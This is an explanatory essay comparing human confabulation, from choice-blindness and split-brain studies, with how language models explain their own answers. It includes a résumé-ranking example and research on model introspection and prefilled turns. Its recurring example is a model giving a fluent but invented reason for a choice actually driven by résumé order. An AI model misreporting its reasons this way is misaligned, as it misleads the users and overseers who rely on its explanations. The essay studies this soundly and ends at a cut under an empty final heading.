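# Choice blindness and the split-brain interpreter as models for how language models explain themselves

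## What it means to invent a reason, and how a language model explains its own answer

People sometimes give sincere, confident reasons for their behaviour that have little to do with what caused it. Psychologists and philosophers call this confabulation. Well-known evidence comes from experiments on choice blindness, in which people defend a choice they never made, and from studies of split-brain patients, who explain actions whose cause the speaking half of the brain never saw. Researchers now use both to describe large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models also give fluent but sometimes wrong reasons for their answers.

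Suppose an employer gives a language model two résumés, Meera's and then Jonas's, and asks which candidate to interview. The model picks Jonas. When the employer asks why, the model replies that Jonas has more database experience, although the two candidates have the same amount. The employer then starts a new conversation with the résumés in the opposite order, and the model picks Meera and cites her database experience. The order of the résumés determined both choices, and the reason the model gave played no part in either.

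The exchange is made up, but *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found the same order effect in four current models. The researchers gave each model pairs of résumés in which one candidate had stronger qualifications, and showed each pair in both orders. All four models picked the stronger candidate more often when that résumé came second, 58% more often for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Those two models picked the stronger candidate less than half the time when that résumé came first.

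### Confabulation and its neighbours

The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti describes a similar human case in *Stranger than Fiction* (2017). A company director says that she hired Tim over Arya because Tim was more confident and had more relevant experience. In fact, Arya was just as confident and experienced, and the director's implicit bias drove the decision. Bortolotti counts an explanation as confabulation when the person does not know some of the key causes of the choice but makes a claim about them without the relevant evidence. The person often then adopts other beliefs that fit the explanation. The director, for example, now also believes that Arya has less relevant experience than Tim.

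Bortolotti counts an explanation as confabulation if it is ill-grounded. It can still be true, because someone with no access to the relevant evidence can be right by accident. In practice most confabulated explanations are false, including nearly all the ones that experimenters have studied.

Confabulation differs from lying because a liar knows the story is untrue. It is harder to distinguish from ordinary factual error, and Bortolotti illustrates the difference with two imaginary shoppers. Each picks the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings, as many people did in an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, and each says that the chosen pair was the brightest. Sylvia chose it because she believed it was the brightest, so she is mistaken about the stockings but explains her choice correctly. Roberto chose his pair because of its position and came up with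 brightness when someone asked, so only he confabulates.

The same distinction applies to the hiring example. Suppose the model had misread Jonas's résumé as showing six years of database work instead of three, and this error had decided the choice. If the model then gave the six years as its reason, it would be correctly explaining a choice based on a mistake. An evaluator who checks the stated reason only against the résumés will find an error whether the model invented the reason or accurately reported a mistaken one, and cannot tell which happened.

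A third shopper, Swati, takes "why did you choose this pair?" as a request for a good reason to choose it, so she doesn't try to report what led her to choose it. Her answer fails as a justification because the pairs are identical, but it isn't a failed report. The employer's question to the model can also be read as a request for either a justification or a report, and much of the text models learn from consists of people justifying decisions.

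Neurologists use the word in an older, narrower sense, for patients who fill gaps in memory. Bortolotti's example is Henry, a man with frontal brain damage who has been married for 30 years and has four children. He says he has been married for four months, and when asked how he can then have four children, he says they are adopted. Like the director, Henry is sincere and fills a gap with something plausible. But he has lost information about his past, whereas the director probably never had the information about what motivated her.

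The term "confabulation" fits language models least well on sincerity. In Bortolotti's account, people who confabulate believe what they say, but nobody has shown that a language model believes its explanations. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, therefore writes only of a "structural analog" of confabulation, meaning output that has the form of a plausible explanation but lacks a connection to the actual cause. This usage describes the output and leaves open what, if anything, the model believes.

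### Access and inference

A report about oneself can come from access or inference. With access, the cause of the behaviour shapes the report by some internal route. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a paper on whether models can control their own internal states, gives the example of hunger, which people can recognise without watching their own behaviour. With inference, a person uses what they did and general beliefs about why people do such things to reach a likely explanation, much as they would for a stranger. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) draws on a family of philosophical accounts in which human introspection works largely by inference.

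Inference is often right. A man who says he took an umbrella because of the dark clouds is probably correct, and so is a neighbour who says it of him. Accuracy therefore does not show whether a report came from inference or introspection. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer-based language model. It may say this because it was trained to, without inspecting its own workings. Lindsey therefore also requires that the report depend on the internal state, so that a different state would have led to a different report, and that this influence not run through the model's own earlier output. He also requires that the model internally represent the fact that it is in that state, though his experiments test this only indirectly.

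Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, separated accuracy from causal dependence. They trained a model to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, each with hidden, randomly generated preferences over five attributes, such as the noise and price of a washing machine. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how much weight each character gave to each attribute. The model couldn't see its earlier choices, and common sense was little help because the preferences were random. Early in training, the model's choices already followed the hidden preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its stated weights barely matched its choices (0.25). After more training on choices alone, this second correlation rose to 0.83.

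Atkinson and colleagues tested whether the accurate reports shared a cause with the choices by measuring which internal components mattered for each task. The two sets overlapped more in models with accurate reports (0.34) than in models with inaccurate ones (0.08), on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern. This is fairly good evidence that some models can report a learned preference through something like access to it. But the evidence comes from models specially trained on a narrow task, and it concerns standing preferences, whereas the employer in the example asked what caused one particular answer.

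### How a model answers, and then explains

A language model's input is one long text, the transcript. In the hiring example it holds the two résumés, the employer's question, any instructions from the company that runs the service, and markers that show whose turn is whose. The answer comes about in these steps:

1. Software cuts the transcript into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. The model computes long lists of numbers for each token, layer after layer. These numbers are its activations. In the usual design, the activations at a token depend on that token and the ones before it, never on later ones.
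3. At the last token, the model produces a score for every token that could come next, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities.
4. The software selects one token and adds it to the end of the transcript. The process then repeats for the next token, until the model produces a token that ends its turn.

The formula in the third step is the softmax function:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

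Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Suppose the only possible tokens are the two names, with a score of 2.5 for "Jonas" and 2.0 for "Meera". At a temperature of 1, "Jonas" has a probability of 62%. At 0.5 this rises to 73%, and at 2 it falls to 56%. The software usually picks a token at random according to these probabilities, so at a temperature of 1 the same model with the same résumés would pick Meera about four times in ten. At a temperature of 0, the software takes the token with the highest score. Roy and colleagues used that setting, so random draws do not explain the order effect they found.

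A language model answers "why?" by the same procedure it uses for any other message. The employer's question follows the model's answer in the transcript, and the same network with the same parameters computes probabilities for the first token of the reply. A phrase about database experience may well get a high probability simply because people who explain hiring decisions write such things. Chacón Sartori concludes that a model asked for an explanation returns probable text without access to the causes the text describes.

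That conclusion goes further than the design supports, because the second answer can draw on more than the words of the first. When the model produces each new token, it can also use activations at earlier tokens, including those at the point just before "Jonas", where the scores for the two names arose. Systems normally store the numbers needed for this, which saves time but adds no information, since the same model could recompute them from the text, apart from small rounding differences. Traces of what led to the choice therefore remain available when the model explains it, but only experiments can settle whether the explanation uses them.

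The random draw leaves no trace except the token it selected. If "Jonas" was drawn with a probability of 62%, part of the true explanation is luck, and no activation from before the draw can contain the outcome. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. That reasoning is in the transcript while the model produces its answer, but some services remove it before the next turn, so the model can't use it when it later explains the answer.

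### Reading one's own output

A model can also draw conclusions about itself from its earlier answers in the transcript, though researchers disagree about whether this counts as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of how it wrote the poem. The last of the six steps in the account was reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. They attribute this to imitation of the many human accounts of writing in the training data. In a second case, a Gemini model looked at the style of its recent responses and correctly reported that its temperature was low. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal kind of introspection because the temperature affected the text, which in turn affected the report.

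In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) say they think this sets the bar too low. If someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes, he can correctly report that he has a fever, but he has learned it the same way anyone else in the room would. The researchers asked four models to write a sentence and then judge whether their own sampling temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered high after a request for a "crazy" sentence and low after a request for a factual one, largely regardless of the real setting. The researchers also made an observer comparison, which tests whether a model explains itself better than an outsider with the same information. The models judged their own temperature no better than other models did.

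Their objection to the definition seems right, because a report that any reader of the text could have made gives no special insight into the model. The experiment is weaker evidence about access in general, because temperature acts on the scores after the network has computed them, so the network has no internal record of the setting. The reasons for a choice between two résumés might be different, since at least some of them must pass through the activations. Results for other kinds of self-report conflict, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on privileged access as mixed.

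### Words that someone else put in the model's turn

Experimenters can also insert text, called a prefill, into the model's own turn in the transcript, and the model then processes it as its own earlier output. In the hiring example, an experimenter could write "Meera" where the model would have produced "Jonas", and then ask the model why it chose her. The turn markers label the word as the model's, and nothing in the text reveals the substitution. This looks much like a choice-blindness experiment, in which people receive the photograph they rejected and explain why they preferred it.

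However, the activations just before the prefill are still those of a model about to answer "Jonas", and Lindsey found that such activations can affect whether a model accepts a prefilled word as intended. He inserted the out-of-place word "bread" in a turn of Claude Opus 4.1, one of Anthropic's models, and in the next turn the model disowned the word as an accident. When he reran the same text but added a pattern that represents "bread" to the activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended. Since the text hadn't changed, the difference must have come from the activations. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable and that the mechanism may be shallow. Even so, the result rules out the simplest view, that a model has only its own words to go on when it explains them.

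In the human experiments, psychologists know which photograph a person chose before the swap, and they assume the person had a preference that the explanation gets wrong. A language model that gave Jonas a probability of 62% and Meera 38% may have had no settled choice until the software drew a token. Or it may have had a settled choice, whose cause was still present in its activations, and produced an unrelated reason anyway. Both cases would look like confabulation to the employer, but only the second is much like a person defending the wrong photograph.

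## Choice blindness: people defend choices they did not make

When a woman says she picked one photograph over another because of the smile, a psychologist usually cannot check this, because she is the only witness to her reasons. Lund University's *Choice Blindness summary* (2011) describes this as a deadlock, since research on human choice depends on such reports. The Lund group, which includes the cognitive scientists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, found a way to test them. They let people make a choice, secretly handed them the option they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. If the answer cites something that only the rejected option has, it cannot be a true account of the original choice.

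### The face experiment

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. The experimenter asked for reasons on six pairs and swapped the faces on three of those, always the 7th, 10th and 14th. Two people saw through the trick because the experimenter performed it badly, so the analysis covers the other 118.

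The swap used a technique from card magic. The experimenter held up two cards, each hiding a second card that showed the other face. After the participant pointed to one, the experimenter laid the pictures face down and slid the hidden card across the table while his sleeve covered the chosen card. The participant picked up the card about two seconds after the picture went out of sight, and explained the choice while looking at the rejected face.

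The researchers varied the viewing time and the similarity of the faces, since both might affect how easy the swap was to catch. Each participant saw the pairs for two seconds, five seconds, or as long as they liked. Some were given pairs of fairly similar faces, and others were given dissimilar pairs. On a scale from 1 (very dissimilar) to 10 (very similar), independent raters gave the similar pairs an average of 5.7 and the dissimilar pairs 3.4.

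Participants showed some sign of noticing during the trial (concurrent detection) on only 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13%. They caught somewhat more with unlimited viewing time than with two or five seconds, which gave similar results. Even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, they caught no more than 27%. Across the whole experiment, the similarity of the faces made no difference.

The researchers interviewed participants afterwards to look for retrospective detection. They began with open questions, such as whether the participant had found anything odd, and later revealed the trick. Participants who then claimed to have noticed something could sort through the pictures and point out the swapped ones. The researchers counted these picks even when the person also pointed to pictures that had not been swapped. With this generous rule, the total detection rate rose to 26%. If they had stopped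 after asking whether anything seemed odd, they would have recorded only one retrospective detection.

Before revealing the trick, the interviewer asked everyone who had voiced no suspicion whether they would notice secret swaps in an experiment. Of the participants who had missed every swap, 84% said they would. When they learned what had happened, many were surprised, and some at first refused to believe it.

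Three smaller computer-based experiments had already produced similar results. Participants caught 19% of swaps between abstract patterns, 32% between women's faces and 37% between men's faces, counting later detections. In the last experiment, an eye tracker confirmed that people looked at the pictures before and after choosing, so looking elsewhere does not explain the missed swaps.

### The reasons people gave

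Raters compared explanations given after a swap with explanations of real choices, without knowing which were which. Most explanations were short, averaging 38 characters after a swap and 33 after a real choice. Participants said "I don't know", laughed and used the past tense about as often after a swap as after a real choice. The raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Participants questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of those explanations.

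Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, examined the wording more closely. They compared the two sets of explanations for signs of uncertainty, detail, emotion, deceit and complexity, and again found few differences.

This similarity may mean that people also make up reasons for their real choices, and the 2005 paper raises the possibility that confabulation is the norm. Or it may mean that people report their real reasons when they have them and invent equally fluent ones when they don't. The comparison cannot show which is true, because nobody knows the true reasons for the unswapped choices. It does show that confidence and detail are poor guides to whether a reason is genuine, and there is no obvious reason to trust them more when a language model explains itself.

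The content of the explanations is more informative than their style. Johansson and colleagues sorted the explanations from swapped trials into eight categories, from clearly invented to clearly truthful. Clearly invented explanations fitted only the face in the participant's hand. One participant who had chosen a blonde woman but was handed a picture of a dark-haired one gave the dark hair as the reason for the choice. Clearly truthful explanations fitted only the original choice. For example, a participant holding a picture of a solemn woman said she had chosen the woman because she smiled. The researchers placed an explanation in either of these two categories only if all three raters agreed.

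Many explanations fitted both faces. "She has a nice face" could be a reason the participant invented for the card in hand, or a vague but accurate report of why they chose the first one, so not every explanation of a swapped choice is a proven confabulation. The remark about the smile also shows that the original choice can influence the explanation even when the participant is holding the wrong picture. A language model's original answer might likewise influence its explanation after someone has replaced that answer.

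### Jam, tea and moral opinions

The effect might have arisen largely because unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) tried the swap on supermarket shoppers, using jam and tea. The shoppers tasted two jams and smelled two teas, said which of each they preferred, and then sampled what they thought was their choice again while explaining it. Each jar had a lid at both ends and held both varieties, separated by a divider, and the experimenter turned it over between the two samplings. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

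*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) extended the research from tastes to moral opinions. Participants filled in a paper survey on a clipboard, rating their agreement with moral statements on a nine-point scale. Two of the statements were on a slip that came away when the participant turned the page, exposing statements with the opposite meaning underneath. The ratings did not change, so someone who had strongly agreed that a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity now appeared to have agreed with the reverse. The experimenter asked the participant to read the statement aloud and explain the rating, and checked the position with a question such as "So you do agree that...?"

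One group rated general moral principles. They corrected about a third of the reversed statements on the spot and reported another 8% afterwards. A second group rated current moral issues. They corrected nearly half on the spot and reported very few afterwards. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one of their two reversed statements. Some of those who objected said they must have misread the statement the first time, and did not suspect a trick.

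These results are harder to dismiss as indifference than those with strangers' faces. People with stronger agreement or disagreement corrected more reversals. But participants still left 31% of reversals uncorrected when they had given the most extreme rating possible, and people who described their moral opinions as strong corrected no more than others. However, a reversal may change only a few words in a long sentence, which is easier to overlook than a different face. The experimenter's question makes it less likely that participants simply overlooked the change, but doesn't rule it out.

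### Noticing a swap and keeping quiet

Participants may also notice a swap but be too polite or unsure to mention it. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that the interviews after the face experiment had ruled this out. The interviews are fairly good evidence against it, because participants had several chances to voice a suspicion, including one after they knew about the trick. But someone who has just confidently explained why they chose a face they had actually rejected may be embarrassed to admit noticing the swap.

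Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested the objection more directly. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between two colour photographs on a computer in each of 30 trials, 8 of which included a swap. After each choice that the participant had to explain, the screen showed the chosen photograph or, in a swap, the rejected one. It stayed up for five seconds while an eye tracker measured the participant's pupils, which widen with surprise. At the end, the researchers revealed the swaps and asked participants to find the swapped pairs on a sheet that showed all 30.

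Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. They later identified 115 (83%) of the 138 swaps they had clearly let pass, which Grassi and colleagues call covert detection. They rarely picked an unswapped pair by mistake. When asked before the reveal whether they had noticed anything special, 30 of the 41 participants mentioned the changed pictures.

Ten people never objected during the experiment. Nine of them later said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. People who knowingly make up reasons for a picture they did not choose are playing along with the task rather than confabulating, because they do not believe what they say, but an observer would have seen eight cases of choice blindness.

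Pupils widened more after a swap than after a real choice, whether or not the participant objected, which supports the same conclusion. This evidence is weaker than the identifications, because a wider pupil does not show that the person was aware of anything. Researchers who found similar widening in an earlier eye-tracking study attributed it to mental effort without awareness. Grassi and colleagues reply that most of their participants could say afterwards which pictures had changed.

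In their second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of women's faces, much like those in the 2005 study. They objected to 60% of the swaps and later identified only 20 (29%) of the 68 they had let pass. Grassi and colleagues combine the two experiments and estimate that people had noticed about two-thirds of the swaps they did not report. That estimate averages two very different results, and the lower one comes from the experiment whose material was closest to the original study's.

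The 29% is probably too low, because people forget faces. Participants later identified only 53% of the face swaps they had objected to aloud, and mistakenly picked about 9% of the unswapped pairs. If they forgot silently noticed swaps and guessed at the same rates, they would have noticed about 47% of the swaps they did not object to aloud. This calculation is rough and based on small numbers, but it is consistent with participants silently noticing some swaps and missing others.

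Covert detection probably doesn't explain most of the original result. Nearly three-quarters of the participants in the photograph experiment mentioned the changes in answer to an open question, whereas the question about anything odd in 2005 would have produced one new detection. Grassi and colleagues also counted a clear reference to the original picture as an objection, while Johansson and colleagues put such explanations in a separate category. And a person who sees the wrong image on a computer can blame the computer or a mistaken key press, but in a card trick, someone who has just watched a card slide across a table has little reason to doubt that it is the same card. Grassi and colleagues accept that their findings may not fully apply to card tricks, though they expect some covert detection there too.

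Telling people to look for swaps can help separate failing to notice a swap from noticing it and saying nothing. In a 2023 preprint, *Choice blindness without deception*, Vogel, Pärnamets, Hall and Johansson reported that people still miss some false feedback when their explicit task is to detect it, so politeness cannot account for those misses. Johansson and colleagues had written in 2005 that most of their participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if told to look for them.

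### What raises and lowers detection

People object more readily when they have reason to think the experimenter makes mistakes. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) ran a computer version of the face task with 77 students. To explain a choice, students clicked on a feature such as "Eyes" or "Mouth", or on "I chose the other card". For two of the three groups, a fake Windows error interrupted the experiment after the eighth pair, and an actor playing the researcher fixed it either expertly or with visible incompetence.

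Before the interruption, all groups caught between 11% and 15% of the swaps. After it, 44% of the students who had met the incompetent researcher caught the next swap, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had seen no error. By the last swap, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Two further experiments, one using gossip in a waiting room and the other a welcome message for 442 people online, also raised detection at the first swap, but the effect again faded.

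Marchant and colleagues explain this with signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty. On this account, a swap produces an internal error signal that varies in strength, and a person objects only when the signal passes a threshold. Doubts about the experimenter lower the threshold, which should also make people object more often when nothing was swapped. This happened in the second and third experiments. People who expected incompetence wrongly objected on 2.9% of unswapped trials in the second experiment and 3.9% in the third, compared with 0.4% and 2.4% of trials for people who expected competence.

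How often people notice the switch therefore depends on what they expect of the situation as well as what they know about their choice. The same may hold when researchers insert an answer into a language model's turn and ask whether the model meant it. The model might accept the answer because it has no usable trace of its own answer, or because the prompt gives it little reason to dispute the transcript.

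However, the first of these experiments also counts against a purely social explanation. Students could object by clicking a button, which is much easier than contradicting someone in person, yet they caught only about one swap in five. Marchant and colleagues add that personality measures such as compliance have consistently failed to predict who misses swaps, although Grassi and colleagues consider that evidence mixed.

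Explicit warnings have had less effect than the incompetent actor. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018) had 119 people identify someone, as a witness might, and then altered their choices. Some participants were warned that errors could occur. They detected the changes sooner, but no more often, than those who were not warned. Across all groups, people caught 19% of the changes at the time and 61% either then or later.

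In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014), Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues found a similar gap in adolescents, who caught about 10% of swaps at the time but more than half in retrospect. Children who chose between toys objected to 51% to 63% of the swaps on the spot. The children may have cared more about the toys, or been less shy about correcting an adult.

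The largest increase in detection came from an interview. In a 2013 experiment by Petitmengin and colleagues, which Marchant and colleagues cite, an interviewer helped participants describe in detail how they had made a choice before asking them to justify it. Participants then caught 80% of the swaps, compared with 33% without this help. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people can access their decision processes if someone guides their attention. A simpler possibility is that describing a choice at length makes the chosen face easier to remember. Either way, people who would normally miss a swap often have enough information to catch it if they review the choice first.

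### Weak preferences and changed minds

Choosing between two strangers' faces has no consequences, and many participants may barely prefer one to the other. In both of their experiments, Grassi and colleagues found that people objected more often when they had been more confident in their choice. With faces, they also objected more often when the two women differed more in attractiveness. Some participants said the choice had been a toss-up. Grassi and colleagues also cite a study in which children chose between familiar brands of chocolate and caught about 85% of the swaps. A chance to win a voucher did not improve detection in one of their own experiments, but the participants were already highly motivated.

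Weak preferences explain why someone might not mind receiving the other face, but not why they then cite dark hair as the reason for their choice when they had chosen a blonde woman. Weak preferences do make it more plausible that the person has changed their mind, and several philosophers have argued that this happens in at least some cases.

The usual interpretation, choice error, is that the participant still prefers the blonde woman and is mistaken about which face she chose. The alternative, choice change, is that she comes to prefer the dark-haired woman after the swap because she believes she chose her. On this view, she correctly reports what she now likes when she praises the dark hair, but wrongly thinks she liked it all along. The philosopher Dominic Lopes, for example, argues that people's beliefs about what they chose can determine what they prefer.

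The main argument for choice change comes from later behaviour. When participants choose again between the same two faces, they tend to pick the one they received in the swap. Strandberg (2020), in *The malleability of political attitudes*, a doctoral thesis from Lund, reports lasting shifts in political opinions after similar manipulations. Defenders of choice change also argue that when people sincerely say what they prefer and give reasons, others should normally believe them. That seems reasonable for statements about the present, but the experimenter asks why the participant *chose* the face, and she often answers in the past tense. The new preference did not exist when she chose, so it can't have caused the choice. Even if choice change is correct, and she therefore knows what she likes now, she still gives a false account of why she pointed at the first card.

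Memory tests give conflicting evidence about whether people lose track of their original choice. *From Change Blindness to Choice Blindness* (Johansson, Hall and Sikström, 2008) found that participants often later remembered the swapped option as the one they had chosen. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), 88 people rated how likeable 20 faces were on a ten-point scale, and the researchers then moved three of each person's ratings by three points. Participants missed about 41% of these changes. But when the researchers told them that some ratings were false and asked for the original ones, they gave the false rating in only 3% of cases. The two studies used different tasks, and the warning in the second may have prompted people to search their memory more carefully. Still, the second study shows that people can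 accept a false record of their judgement while remembering the real one fairly well.

Choice change may describe a language model better than choice error does. In the hiring example, inserting "Meera" in the model's turn can change which candidate it would recommend if asked again. The reasons it gives might then fit its current output but not explain why it would originally have chosen Jonas.

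### How well the effect replicates

Researchers have found choice blindness in many settings. Strandberg lists studies with voices, financial decisions and psychiatric symptoms, among others. Most of these are conceptual replications, which test the same idea with a different task, and many come from the Lund group or its collaborators.

The face experiment has fewer close repetitions. The textbook *Psych in Real Life* (UCF Pressbooks) describes a BBC re-enactment in which 80% of participants noticed no swap, but nobody published a scientific report of it. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes a computer version run in Singapore, which had results similar to the original, according to the same textbook. Marchant and colleagues used different faces and a button for objections, and their students caught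 13% of the first swaps before any interruption, the same percentage as in 2005. Without the guided interview, Petitmengin and colleagues' participants missed most swaps but caught 33%, well above the original figure.

Detection rates vary widely, as the following results show. The final column includes swaps that people reported or identified only afterwards.

| Study | Material | Caught at the time | Caught in total |
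|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, 2005 | Women's faces on cards | 13% | 26% at most |
| Hall and colleagues, 2012 | General moral principles | About 33% | About 41% |
| Sagana and colleagues, 2018 | Witness identifications | 19% | 61% |
| Grassi and colleagues, 2025 | Women's faces on a screen | 60% | 72% |
| Grassi and colleagues, 2025 | Colour photographs on a screen | 56% | 92% |

The totals are not strictly comparable, because the researchers used different methods to identify later detections. Grassi and colleagues also used eight swaps per person rather than two or three, and people became more likely to object with each additional swap. In their photograph experiment, only 24% objected to the first swap.

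None of these studies found that people catch every swap. The colour-photograph experiment comes closest to a failed replication, since participants either reported or later identified all but about 8% of the swaps. Grassi and colleagues conclude that changing the material was enough to remove almost all real choice blindness. Their face experiment and the supermarket study suggest that the effect still occurs with other materials. However, the 13% from 2005 is not a general measure of how often people notice that a choice is not their own.

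## Split-brain patients and the left-hemisphere interpreter

In a choice-blindness experiment, the psychologist knows which photograph a person picked, but can only estimate how much of that choice the person remembers and whether they noticed the swap. Experiments on split-brain patients reduce this uncertainty. A surgeon has cut the main connection between the two halves of the patient's brain, so a researcher can show the cause of an action to one half and ask a question that only the other half can answer in speech. If the patient still gives a reason, they probably gave it without knowing the cause.

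### How the method works

The brain's two hemispheres exchange information mainly through the corpus callosum, a thick bundle of nerve fibres. Surgeons sometimes cut it in people with severe epilepsy to stop seizures from spreading. After they recover, patients show remarkably few effects. According to *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study consciousness the way we do today* (2020), co-written by the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, this puzzled the brain researcher Roger Sperry, who began testing cats and monkeys to find out what the corpus callosum does. In the 1960s Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others began testing human patients.

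The human tests depend on how the eyes connect to the brain. Everything to the left of the point a person is looking at reaches the right hemisphere, and everything to the right of it reaches the left hemisphere. This is true for each eye, so covering one eye would not limit a picture to one hemisphere. Instead, researchers have the patient look at a dot in the middle of a screen, then flash a picture to one side of it. The flash, which lasted 100 to 150 milliseconds in one set of experiments, ends before the patient can look directly at the picture. In daily life people move their eyes all the time, so both hemispheres usually receive the same scene, which is one reason the effects of the surgery are hard to see.

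In most people, only the left hemisphere can produce speech. Each hemisphere controls the fingers of the opposite hand, although both can move either upper arm. Patients can therefore name a picture shown on the right of the screen. If the picture is on the left, they say they saw nothing, but they can point to a matching object with the left hand.

*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A researcher flashes "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient reports only "dog", but when asked to use their left hand to draw what they saw, they draw a fire. They never report a hot dog, because neither hemisphere has both words. Another patient, known as Joe, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after "Texas" appeared on the left. *Split-Brain* (De Haan and colleagues, 2020) reports that his spoken comments showed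 no insight into why he had drawn it.

### The chicken claw and the snow scene

The best-known invented explanation came from a patient called P.S. *A Divided Mind* (LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, 1977) describes him as a right-handed boy who had severe convulsions at about age two, starting in the left side of his brain. He then seemed to develop normally until age ten, when the seizures returned and resisted treatment. In January 1976 a surgeon cut his corpus callosum completely.

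*The Integrated Mind* (1978), by Gazzaniga and LeDoux, describes the trial that made him famous. The researchers flashed a chicken claw to his left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right, then asked him to point to cards that went with what he had seen. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. Both choices were correct, since a shovel clears snow. When the researchers asked why he had chosen each card, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

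The cards lay in full view, so the two hemispheres differed only in what the flash had shown them:

| Step | Information in the left hemisphere | Information in the right hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| Flash | Chicken claw | Snow scene |
| Choosing | All the cards, and a reason to pick the chicken | All the cards, and a reason to pick the shovel |
| After pointing | Which cards both hands had chosen, but not why the left hand chose the shovel | Which cards both hands had chosen, but not why the right hand chose the chicken |
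| Explaining | The question, and the ability to answer aloud | The question, but no ability to answer aloud |

When P.S. answered, his left hemisphere had seen the claw, could see his left hand pointing to the shovel, and knew about farms in general. A chicken shed connects the claw with the shovel. A stranger who had seen only the claw and the two chosen cards might well have guessed the same explanation, so P.S. was relying on inference, and his answer counts as confabulation in Bortolotti's sense.

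P.S.'s answer combined a correct explanation with an invented one. He really had chosen the chicken because of the claw. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* (2014), a review of how each hemisphere reasons, quotes him as starting with "Oh, that's simple" before giving both explanations. Nothing in his manner distinguished the one he had grounds for from the one he didn't. The researchers knew what had caused both of his choices, whereas in the face experiment nobody knew the true reasons for the real choices.

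They also had good evidence that the snow scene had not reached the part of his brain that controlled speech. In related tests, LeDoux and colleagues flashed words to his right hemisphere and found that he could not name them. His answer about the shovel also supports this, since he would have had an easier and better reason to give if he had known about the snow.

But the information was still in his brain. P.S. was unusual because his right hemisphere could understand written and spoken language and answer by spelling. LeDoux and colleagues asked him questions aloud with the key words missing, such as "Who blank?", and flashed the missing words, in this case "are you?", to his right hemisphere. P.S. then arranged Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand, to spell "Paul". When they asked in the same way what job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race", but soon afterwards he said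 aloud that he would be a draftsman.

P.S. might therefore have been able to spell the right reason for choosing the shovel while giving the wrong one aloud. His spoken explanation failed because the cause, though still represented in his brain, had no route to speech. Anyone who compares a language model with P.S. needs to find a similar disconnection inside the model, and researchers disagree about which part would correspond to which hemisphere.

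### Commands that the speaking hemisphere never received

In a second kind of trial, researchers flashed a written command to the right hemisphere and asked about the action that followed. Macmillan's *Our Divided Brain*, part of a psychology textbook, describes a patient who started walking in response to the command "Walk". When someone asked why, he said, "I'm going into the house to get a Coke."

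These trials avoid one weakness of the shovel case. "You need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed" could be an answer to a different question, about how a shovel fits with the other pictures. Swati, the third of Bortolotti's shoppers, makes the same substitution. But the walking patient explained his own movement by naming an intention, which is hard to read as anything but a claim about why he was moving.

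The intention may have been real by the time he mentioned it. Someone who finds himself walking to the door might then decide that he wants a drink. The choice-change account says something similar about people holding the wrong photograph. Wanting a drink might explain why he kept walking, but not why he started.

Few patients can take part in such trials, because the right hemisphere has to be able to read the command. Gazzaniga wrote in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998) that the first three patients he and his colleagues studied were unusual in this respect, and that most people's right hemispheres cannot handle even the simplest language. LeDoux and colleagues similarly warned that P.S. showed what can exist in a right hemisphere, and that they did not mean to describe the normal case.

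### From one patient to every brain

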